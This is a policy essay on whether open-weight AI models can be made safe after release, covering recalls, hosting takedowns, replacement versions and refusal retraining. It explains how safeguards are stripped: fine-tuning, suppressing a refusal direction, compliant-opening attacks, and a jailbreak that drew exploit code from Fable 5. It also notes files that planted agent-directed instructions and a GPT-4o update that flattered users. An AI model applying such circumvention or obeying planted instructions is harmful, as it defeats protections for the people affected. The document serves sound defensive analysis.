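# Can a capable AI model released without safeguards be made safe afterwards?

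## What it would mean to make a released model safe

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download, run on their own machines and change. OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published such models. Researchers use them to study how AI works, small firms build products on them, and organisations with sensitive data can run them without sending that data to an outside company. People who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon can download them too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document from the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, says the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only several months. It also warns that some models might enable acute forms of misuse if released openly, even with safeguards, meaning anything intended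 to stop harmful use. If such a danger is discovered only after release, other people already have copies of the model, and it is unclear what any repair could still achieve.

### What is in the file

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units. The weights are numbers that record the strength of each connection. Training software sets them by adjusting them repeatedly to reduce the model's errors. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion weights in a file of about 65 gigabytes. The file fits on a cheap portable drive, and the model runs on a single data-centre graphics chip. Training it took 2.1 million hours of chip time, or about 240 years on one chip, and anyone can download the resulting weights for free.

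Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns subjects such as grammar, chemistry and programming from an enormous body of text, trillions of word fragments in the case of gpt-oss. Post-training then uses far smaller sets of examples and a system of rewards to turn the raw model into an assistant. Refusals come from this second stage. OpenAI used post-training to teach the gpt-oss models to decline requests for illicit advice, after filtering hazardous biological material out of the pretraining text. The order matters for any repair because refusal training does not remove what the model learned in pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

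Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples. A law firm might fine-tune a downloaded model on legal drafting, or a university might fine-tune one on a language that the original developer neglected. A developer can also use fine-tuning to train refusals into a released model, but a stranger can use the same procedure to remove them.

### Release and leak

Weights can become public because the developer publishes them or because someone steals or leaks them. A developer who plans an open release has time to train in refusals, test what happens when they are removed, and write documentation, but a theft or leak allows no such preparation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, discusses theft. Closed models are attractive targets because they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop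 and are on average more capable than open ones. Thieves do not get the filters that ran on the company's servers, and they face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain the company. As of December 2025, the report had found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

A leak may be easier to deal with than an open release in one respect, because the model can stay in a few hands. A government or criminal group that steals a model for its own advantage has reason to keep it private. Anyone can download an openly released model. Casper and colleagues put the downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, at more than three million a month.

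### Three meanings of "made safe"

People who say that a released model has become safe may have any of three things in mind.

In the narrowest sense, making a released model safe means making the developer's current version safe. Someone who visits the official page today gets a model that declines dangerous requests or lacks the dangerous knowledge. The developer can do this alone and test whether it worked.

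A wider meaning is that most copies in use are safe. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, this is equivalent to the narrower meaning. In April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI removed the update from its service by restoring an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not reverse. Owners of downloaded copies decide whether to update. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a fix to an open-weight model works only if the developers who build on that model adopt it. It is hard to check how many have, because download figures do not show which copies are still running.

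In the broadest sense, a released model has been made safe if the world is no worse off than if the developer had never released it. This is a claim about harm, which inspecting the model cannot settle. Developers already use a similar idea called marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds beyond what other available tools already allow. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the company judged its own open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company fine-tuned variants to comply with harmful requests, found them comparable to other open-weight models on biological, chemical and cyber tasks, and concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. OpenAI ran a similar evaluation of gpt-oss-120b and found that existing open models came close to its maliciously fine-tuned version on most biological tests. For these evaluations, both companies assumed that their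 models' refusals would not last.

By this standard, a dangerous model may need no repair, because equally dangerous ones can already be downloaded. It may also become less dangerous with no change to its weights, as defences improve. The standard's weakness is its baseline. A developer who compares each release with the last one may find only a small increase in risk every time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can compound into a large one. Comparing the model with a world in which nobody had released any of these models would give a different result, but that comparison is much harder to make.

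An invented case shows how much the three can differ. A company releases a model in March, and 10,000 people download it. In May, researchers discover that the model can plan and carry out break-ins to hospital computer networks. In June, the company takes the March file off its page and publishes a repaired version that refuses all requests for help with such break-ins. By September, 4,000 owners have switched. The other 6,000, including 20 people who extort money from hospitals, have not switched, either because they never heard about the problem or because they prefer not to change working products built on the March file.

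The developer's current version is now safe, but most copies in use are not, and the 20 extortionists still have the tool they had in May. Suppose instead that the company's publicity persuades 9,980 owners to switch. Safe copies would then outnumber unsafe ones by 499 to one, but the hospitals would still face the same 20 attackers with the same software.

### Refusing, not knowing, and filtering

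The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* distinguishes safeguards inside the model, safeguards in the software around it, and procedures such as audits and staged access. ChatGPT, for example, combines OpenAI's models with software that provides a chat interface, web access and checks on content. When the weights are public, whoever runs the model decides whether to use such checks and can easily disable them. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that some businesses using gpt-oss will have to add their own protections to match those in its hosted products. Filters are still useful because they protect an honest company's customers from accidents and stop some misuse by people with little skill. But only safeguards in the weights can work against a determined person who has the file.

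In ordinary use, a model that refuses to give a dangerous answer can look identical to one that never learned it, but the first is easier to make dangerous by fine-tuning. Its weights still contain the knowledge, so an attacker only has to train it to stop refusing. To get the answer from the second model, the attacker has to find the relevant material and train the model on it. This is why Thinking Machines does not count refusals as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release, and why Tse and colleagues regard filtering the pretraining text as one of the most durable defences now available.

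Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data has limits. Casper and colleagues describe a model without knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them when a user supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer. Filtering also comes too late for a model that is already public. The nearest substitute is unlearning, which tries to remove a body of knowledge after training, but it may act more like a hidden refusal, leaving the knowledge in the model.

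### The argument against repair

The case that nothing done after release can make a dangerous model safe, in the widest of the three meanings, rests on five premises.

1. Original copies survive, within reach of the people who want them.
2. People who want the dangerous capability will not switch to a repaired version.
3. Anyone with the file can cheaply undo safeguards in the weights.
4. Nobody can watch what people do with a model on their own machines.
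5. The capability stays harmful long enough to matter.

The survival of original copies is the least disputed premise. Tse and colleagues write that open-weight models "cannot be retroactively closed", and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that they come with "no undo button". The premise also requires that the copies stay within reach, because criminals cannot use a file they cannot find. Hosting sites can delete a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, though motivated ones can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

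The claim that such people will not switch is about incentives, and it has been studied less directly. Someone who wants the dangerous capability has little reason to switch to a repaired version that lacks it. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed appeared after its release, so there is plainly demand for models that do not refuse. The count does not measure how much of that demand is malicious, and some of it presumably comes from people annoyed by refusals of harmless requests. If the flaw is one that nobody wants, such as giving wrong drug doses or writing insecure code, users have every reason to update, and a repair can do a great deal of good. The claim may also fail if the repaired version is much better at everything else, since an attacker might then want the newer model and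 try to strip its safeguards.

People on opposite sides of the debate over open release accept that safeguards in a model's weights are easy to undo. The UK AI Security Institute says that dozens of training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo safeguards added by current fine-tuning methods. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting access, concedes that they are easy to undo. With stronger defences, some models withstand thousands of training steps, or updates to the weights. Casper and colleagues caution that even an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this harder.

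How much private use goes unnoticed depends partly on the model's size. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how users can copy, modify, host and pass on a model outside the original developer's view once they download it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model that is available from one that people can use. They calculate that Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's largest open models, needs at least eight high-end chips, which cost $200,000 or more, not including servers. Many people who want a model of that size will rent machines or pay a hosting company, and a company that serves the model to others can identify users, monitor them and cut them off. By contrast, the larger gpt-oss model needs one such chip, and the smaller one runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

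Some capabilities stay harmful longer than others. Skill at finding flaws in today's software loses some of its value as owners patch their systems, and Thinking Machines argues for similar reasons that a model too risky to release now may become acceptable later. There is no comparable patch for knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, though better screening of DNA orders may make that knowledge harder to use.

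### Why the first two premises are enough

Repairing a model's weights produces a new file and leaves the original unchanged. The repair can reduce deliberate harm only if some people who would have used the original use the repaired version instead. If everyone who wants the dangerous capability can get the original and prefers it, no one will switch, and even a repair that removed every trace of the dangerous knowledge would prevent no more deliberate misuse than a clumsy one.

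A little arithmetic shows where the other premises come in. Let *s* be the share of would-be misusers who can get only the repaired version. Let *r* be the share of that group who regain the capability anyway, by undoing the repair themselves or by finding a copy in which someone else has undone it. If all would-be misusers are equally dangerous, the share of misuse that the repair prevents is

*s* × (1 − *r*).

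The first two premises together make *s* zero. If safeguards are easy to remove, *r* moves towards one. Either is enough to bring the product to zero or close to it, so better tamper resistance (the effort needed to defeat a safeguard by changing the weights) does not make a model safe when copies of the original are everywhere. When *s* is above zero, the durability of the safeguard matters. If half of the would-be misusers have only the repaired version and nine in ten of those regain the capability, the repair prevents 5 per cent of the misuse. If only two in ten regain it, the repair prevents 40 per cent.

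The number of people with the skill to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to *r*. Tse and colleagues point out that users with few resources need not strip the safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result for anyone to download. A single capable person who is willing to share can raise *r* from near zero to near one. A safeguard that costs $10,000 to defeat keeps out most individuals only until somebody pays to remove it and publishes the modified model.

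The remaining two premises deal with remedies that leave the weights alone. If someone could watch private use, the authorities could catch the 20 extortionists while they still held the March file. If hospitals needed only a few weeks to close the weaknesses that the model exploits, the surviving copies would not matter much.

### When the strength of a safeguard still matters

Three situations put *s* well above zero. One is a leak in which few people hold the original. If a thief keeps the stolen file private and the company later publishes the same model with safeguards, almost everyone else who might misuse it has to start from the protected version. The thief remains as dangerous as before, and whether that is tolerable depends on who the thief is.

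A more common case is the developer's next model. No original copy is in circulation before release, so anyone who wants to misuse the model must start with the version the developer releases. The developer can also filter the training text before training the model, or hold back the weights until testing is complete, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 according to Tse and colleagues. Older models remain in circulation, so safeguards on a new model can protect only against the misuse of capabilities that older models lack. They matter most when the new model is much more capable than its predecessors.

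Other users have only the repaired version because they downloaded the model from the official page after the swap. Most of them mean no harm, and the few who might misuse a model on impulse may not look for an older file. If these users undo the repair, it is usually by accident. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and Özcan and colleagues note that standard evaluations often fail to detect the change. A company that fine-tunes the repaired version for its own business may therefore lose the repair without finding out.

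## Recalling the copies or replacing them

The developer of a dangerous released model can try to recall the copies or persuade their owners to replace them with a repaired version. Past attempts give some evidence about whether original copies always survive and who switches to a new version.

### Developers who withdrew their weights

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a link to the entire package appeared on the message board 4chan a week later. The link led to a peer-to-peer network, in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to each other, so there was no central host that Meta could ask to delete the files.

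Users also put the model on ordinary websites, where Meta could act. Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing software, demanding the removal of a repository that it said helped people download LLaMA. Other users had copied the repository, and Meta's agent declared that most or all of the copies infringed to the same extent. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

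Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reports that the affected user filed a counter-notice, arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection. GitHub restored it, and Meta does not appear to have taken further legal action. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the company waits 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice and then restores the content unless the copyright owner has gone to court. A copyright owner can therefore take down hundreds of pages with one notice, but may have to sue each person who objects in order to keep them down.

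In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak (US Senate, 2023). They argued that developers can update a centralised model in response to abuse, while an open one, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". They also asked what Meta had done to track the distribution and use of LLaMA. Meta had a list of approved researchers, but it could not cover people who got the model from one another.

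Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers published in April 2024, deleting it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes a news report that the company required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. The board tested whether a model could carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content. On 16 April, the team publicly apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, in a post that Android Authority reproduces.

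The model spread within a few hours. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to the same two sites. At least one company was also selling access to it. The hosting company OctoAI wrote in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* that Microsoft had withdrawn the model almost as fast as OctoAI could launch it. OctoAI still invited readers to try the model, and ran its own toxicity tests.

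However, nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 was dangerous. Microsoft's team had skipped a test, and the model was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, which another company had already released. The people who kept and shared it had little reason to think they were doing harm. If Microsoft had announced that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, some of them might have deleted their copies, but anyone looking for such help would also have learned which model to find.

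Both cases also became news because the copies survived. If a little-known developer withdrew a model after a dozen downloads and everyone who had a copy lost interest, no journalist would write about it. The record therefore strongly supports the premise that original copies survive when a model is popular, but supports it much more weakly when hardly anyone noticed the release. But a model with an unusual and dangerous capability is likely to be popular.

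### What hosting sites can remove

Most people download models from Hugging Face and similar sites, so these sites can make a file much harder to find by removing it. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, the company took down a model that its creator had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks.

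Thousands of similar models stayed up. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards stripped out, and that many remained in November. The creator of the deleted model still had other stripped models on the site and had updated one of them in the previous few days. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others advertised for the same purpose.

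Part of the explanation may be that the policy depends on what a model is for, and a model that never refuses is not necessarily designed for break-ins. Hugging Face could delete every model with those labels if it chose to, so the 6,500 models are poor evidence that removal is impossible. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this was different from making stripped models available to everyone. On that view, deleting the stripped models would help against people who lack the skill or patience to remove safeguards themselves.

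How long removing a model from one site would help depends on whether other sites host it. After pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models that recreate real people's likenesses. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

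Copies can survive even when no host has a reason to keep them. By 29 November 2026, Hugging Face had disabled five repositories in which a security company had found malicious files. Two contained a Windows trojan, a program that attacks the computer of anyone who opens it, and the other three contained instructions meant to trick AI agents into running a script from the internet. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that one of the files was still available from another host, where the page showed 173 downloads. Disabling the repositories also didn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

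KIberblick identified the surviving copy without downloading it, by comparing cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never share one. Hosts that share lists of hashes could therefore automatically block exact copies of a withdrawn model. But changing a single weight or converting the file to another format produces a new hash, so the method misses altered copies.

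### Withdrawing a model that nobody has downloaded

OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update in April 2025 by changing which version of the model its servers ran. Users did not have to cooperate, because they sent their requests to those servers and had never held the weights themselves.

A more drastic withdrawal followed in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or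 outside the country.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order came at 5:21 p.m. and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A US official confirmed to the press that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had shut off both models for all customers. Amazon's cloud division, which resold access, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke the models for "all users in all regions", LBC reported.

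Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and that it blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, and every customer who returned got the version with the new classifier. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, anyone who downloaded them in the three days before the order could have kept using the model without the classifier.

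The order took a product away from people who had done nothing wrong, and the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic complied but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what it considered a narrow flaw. The company also couldn't take back answers users had already saved. But whether or not the order was wise, it shut off the model within about a day, which no government could do with a model that people had already downloaded.

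### What a recall order can reach

Governments can also order a company to withdraw an open-weight model. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. If the provider does not comply, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

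The Act defines the withdrawal of an AI system as a measure to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall goes further and aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. These definitions suit a product with known buyers, such as a medical device that contains AI software, but they are hard to apply to a file. The provider of an open-weight model usually does not know who has it and cannot disable it. Someone who returns the file, or shows an inspector that it has been deleted, may still have another copy.

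An order could still accomplish a good deal. The provider would have to take down its official page. Established hosting companies, which have offices and bank accounts, would probably remove the model too, and businesses with products built on it would face questions from their lawyers and insurers. Casper and colleagues write that ending service to a model can make it much less accessible but cannot reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies. In the invented hospital case, an order might persuade most of the 6,000 owners who had not switched, especially those who had never heard about the problem. But the 20 extortionists among them already risk prison, and a recall notice would give them no new reason to obey.

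Private law is an even weaker tool. After a leak, the developer can claim copyright, as Meta did with LLaMA, but the counter-notice in that case shows that people dispute whether copyright protects model weights at all. A trade-secret claim may work against the thief or a competitor who knowingly took the stolen file, but it gets harder to sustain as the file spreads, because the law protects information only while it remains secret.

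A developer who published the weights deliberately has even weaker legal grounds for recalling them. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence as long as they follow its terms. Other developers attach conditions on use, but these are difficult to enforce. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's open models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although the licence prohibited military purposes. They also write that, because misuse is difficult to monitor after an open release, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that build on their models.

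### Moving users to a repaired version

To replace a released model, the developer publishes a better file and relies on people to choose it. Nobody has to find the old copies. A phone app typically updates itself, but a downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes or replaces it.

For many owners, replacing a copy takes more than a download. People who run models on laptops often use compressed versions that volunteers have made from the developer's file, so they have to wait until someone converts the repaired model. A company that has fine-tuned the original has a separate set of weights, which the developer's repair does not change. It has to repeat its fine-tuning on the repaired version and test its product again. If the flaw has never caused it any trouble, it may see little reason to spend the money.

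There is little data on how quickly users switch. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. New models can therefore attract a large share of downloads within months, but the figure doesn't include older copies that people still run. People also had a reason to try those newer models because they could do things that older ones could not. A user who never noticed the flaw has no such reason to switch to a repaired version of the same model. A developer who wants people to switch would do well to combine the repair with an improvement.

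Hosting companies can move their customers to a new model much faster. OctoAI listed WizardLM-2 under the generic name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to keep switching the model behind that name to the best available variant. Customers using that name would have got the new model without doing anything. The same arrangement allowed OctoAI to keep serving a model that its developer had withdrawn, so how quickly the model was replaced depended on what the host wanted.

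A repaired model that was also more capable would attract attackers as well. The stripped models that Stokel-Walker describes include versions of several of the newest open-weight models, so the people who make and download them seem willing to switch to a more capable model once somebody has removed its safeguards.

### The attacker's cheapest option

Someone who wants a dangerous capability has at least three ways to get it. They can obtain the original copy, take the repaired version and undo the repair, or use another model that can do the same job. Let *O*, *U* and *A* be the costs of these options, including time, skill and the risk of getting caught as well as money. An attacker who knows about all three and chooses the cheapest pays

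min(*O*, *U*, *A*).

Suppose that undoing a repair costs an attacker $100, and the developer then finds a safeguard that costs $10,000 to undo. Using another, less capable model for the job would cost $500, because it needs more attempts and supervision. The table shows what the attacker pays in several situations. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Original copy (*O*) | Undoing the repair (*U*) | Another model (*A*) | Attacker pays |
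|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original is free, weak safeguard | $0 | $100 | $500 | $0 |
| Original is free, strong safeguard | $0 | $10,000 | $500 | $0 |
| Original is hard to get, weak safeguard | $2,000 | $100 | $500 | $100 |
| Original is hard to get, strong safeguard | $2,000 | $10,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Original is hard to get, strong safeguard, no cheap alternative | $2,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $2,000 |

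While the original model is free, the hundredfold improvement in the safeguard adds nothing to the attacker's cost. Taking down copies without improving the safeguard raises the price of the original from nothing to $2,000, but the attacker pays only $100 to undo the weak repair instead. With both measures in place, the attacker switches to the other model, which costs $500. Further spending on a safeguard is wasted once the attacker has a cheaper option than undoing it.

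The last row resembles a case in which a model far ahead of its rivals has leaked, but few people have a copy. If the safeguard in that case were weak, the attacker would pay $100 instead of $2,000.

The June 2026 dispute is a real example of the third option. Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one vulnerability, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Cutting off Fable 5 would have barely hindered an attacker who wanted that particular piece of code.

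Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it was contesting the order when it first made the argument. The finding also covers only one easy task. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and on the hardest of those tasks a substitute would have been expensive or unavailable. Whether another model is a cheap substitute must be assessed separately for each capability, and reassessed whenever a new model is released.

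The effort required also differs from person to person. A criminal group with a programmer may find the original in minutes, while a teenager with a laptop may not know that it exists. Once someone posts a copy of the repaired version with the safeguards removed, *U* for everybody else falls to the effort of downloading it.

### People who use whatever version they are given

The calculation assumes that the user wants the dangerous capability and will compare ways of getting it. Most people who use a language model aren't looking for that capability. They use the version on the official page, or the one a host or app has chosen for them, and rarely look into its history, so an older file that still exists somewhere hardly affects them.

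Many of the harms that lead developers to repair a model come from this ordinary use. Suppose a model gives a dangerously wrong drug dose in one of every 1,000 medical answers, and a repaired version does so in one of every 10,000. If 80 per cent of use moves to the repaired version, the number of dangerous answers falls by 72 per cent, even if no one tracks down the remaining copies. The flattery and encouragement of self-harm in the GPT-4o update were flaws of this sort. If they had appeared in an open-weight model, a new default version could have protected a large share of the people at risk, although more slowly than OpenAI's rollback did.

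Defaults may also stop some people who would misuse a model on impulse, but it is hard to say how many, because someone who gives up after a refusal leaves little trace. Defaults are most useful where a great many people would cause damage unintentionally, and least useful where a few determined people could do most of the damage, as with biological weapons.

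## Training refusals back in

Developers who want to make the default version of a released model safer usually start by training it to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training works on a finished model, needs little data, and requires no help from the original developer, so anyone who has the weights can do it. In 2025, Microsoft and several academic groups tried it on DeepSeek-R1 and on smaller models derived from it. Their repairs made harmful answers rarer but sometimes weakened the model's reasoning, and such repairs remain easy to reverse.

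### How a developer trains a model to refuse

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one of the more likely ones. Refusal training adjusts the model's weights so that, after a harmful request, the tokens of a refusal become likely and those of a helpful answer unlikely.

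The simplest way to do this is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects harmful requests, writes a suitable refusal for each, and trains the model to reproduce the refusals. For a refusal made up of tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the training software minimises a quantity called the loss:

loss = −[ln *p*(*w*₁) + ln *p*(*w*₂) + … + ln *p*(*w*ₙ)]

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the request and the tokens before it. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if its probability is already high, and a lot if its probability is very low. Developers mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything.

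A small number of safety examples can make a model much safer. LLaMA, the Meta model that leaked in 2023, had no refusal training. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned it to follow instructions and included a few hundred safety examples, about 3 per cent of the training set. The resulting model was much safer than a version trained without them, and about as capable. When the researchers added many more safety examples, the model started to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer program.

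In preference training, a person or another AI model picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer can reward refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones without writing an example answer for each request.

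Both methods usually penalise large changes in the model's probabilities. Without this penalty, the model might get worse at other tasks or learn odd tricks that earn high scores from the grader. The penalty also helps explain why dangerous knowledge survives refusal training, since it discourages changes to what the model knows.

### Why the change is shallow

The formula for the loss suggests why training changes some parts of an answer much more than others. Suppose that, after a harmful request, a raw model gives a 1 per cent probability to the opening of a refusal, treated here as one token. Once that opening is in place, the rest of the refusal is easy to predict, and the model gives 90 per cent to each of the next ten tokens. The opening adds about 4.6 to the loss, and the ten later tokens add about 1.1 in total. These figures are invented, but they show how the first word or two can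 account for about four-fifths of the loss that training has to reduce.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues report a similar pattern in real models. They compared the probabilities that safety-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma gave to each token of harmful answers with those from the raw versions, which had no refusal training. The probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. More than 96 per cent of the trained models' refusals began with one of a few stock phrases. Even the raw models mostly went on to refuse if their answer began with such a phrase.

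A compliant opening can also lead a model trained to refuse into giving a harmful answer. When the trained version of Llama 2 was given the start of a compliant answer, it went on to produce something harmful about half the time. It almost never did so when it wrote the opening itself. Qi and colleagues then trained the model on answers that start harmfully and turn back into a refusal, which cut the failure rate to less than 5 per cent. A developer repairing a released model could use the same kind of example to make its refusals harder to bypass for users who can only send it text. This training offers much less protection against someone who can retrain the weights.

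In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied refusal in the internal signals of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A "direction" in that space is a particular combination of numbers that rise and fall together. In each model, they found one direction on which refusal largely depended. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was suppressed, while keeping most of their other abilities, and refused even harmless requests when it was strengthened.

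Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found several directions that can each control refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that a model has one internal signal for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Some attacks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely unchanged, so the model answers a request that it still represents as harmful.

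If that is right, it helps explain why refusal training needs so few examples. A raw model has already learned enough from text about crime and injury to recognise a dangerous request. Training mainly has to connect that recognition to a refusal, and the connection is also easy to break.

### Repairs to DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone modify the model and publish the result. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its reasoning came close to that of the best closed models of the time, but its refusals were much weaker. Cisco's *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful requests when researchers used an automated search for wordings that would get past its refusals.

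In April, Microsoft published MAI-DS-R1, a version of the full R1 model, which has 671 billion weights. The company fine-tuned it on about 110,000 examples of safety and refusal from a public dataset. R1 refused or evaded many questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, so Microsoft also used about 350,000 examples in several languages to train the model to answer them. According to Microsoft, the fine-tuned model responded to 99.3 per cent of questions on those subjects, produced about half as much harmful content as the original, and reasoned about as well.

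Microsoft removed one set of refusals and strengthened another in the same project, using the same kind of training. A refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and a refusal to help with a bomb are both habits of answering that training on further examples can change. Microsoft tested its own product, and halving the harmful content still leaves a good deal of it. But the company showed that an outsider can improve the safety of a very large model without rebuilding it.

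An academic group used far less data in *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang et al., 2025). They gave R1 harmful requests with instructions to reason about the risk and refuse, and collected 15,000 of its answers. They trained smaller models on these answers, the largest with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek had made those models by training existing ones on R1's output, so the new examples matched their usual style of reasoning. The researchers measured harm on a scale from 0 to 1 while an automated attacker reworded each request. For the largest model, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.27 under one attack method and from 0.61 to 0.10 under another. Reasoning scores stayed about the same, but the retrained models refused more harmless requests.

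In *STAR-1*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Across the R1-derived models they trained, safety scores rose by 40 per cent on average and reasoning scores fell by 1.1 per cent. These projects used different tests, so we can't tell from their results which method is best. But the results do show that data is not the main obstacle, since a small team can write or generate a thousand examples.

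### The price in reasoning and in harmless requests

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at other tasks. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with a reasoning model of 32 billion weights that gave harmful answers to about 60 per cent of harmful requests. They trained it on examples in which a single short thought that it should not answer preceded a refusal. Harmful answers fell to less than 1 per cent, but average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63 per cent to 32 per cent. Training on examples with longer reasoning instead lowered accuracy by only about 7 percentage points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31 per cent of harmful requests.

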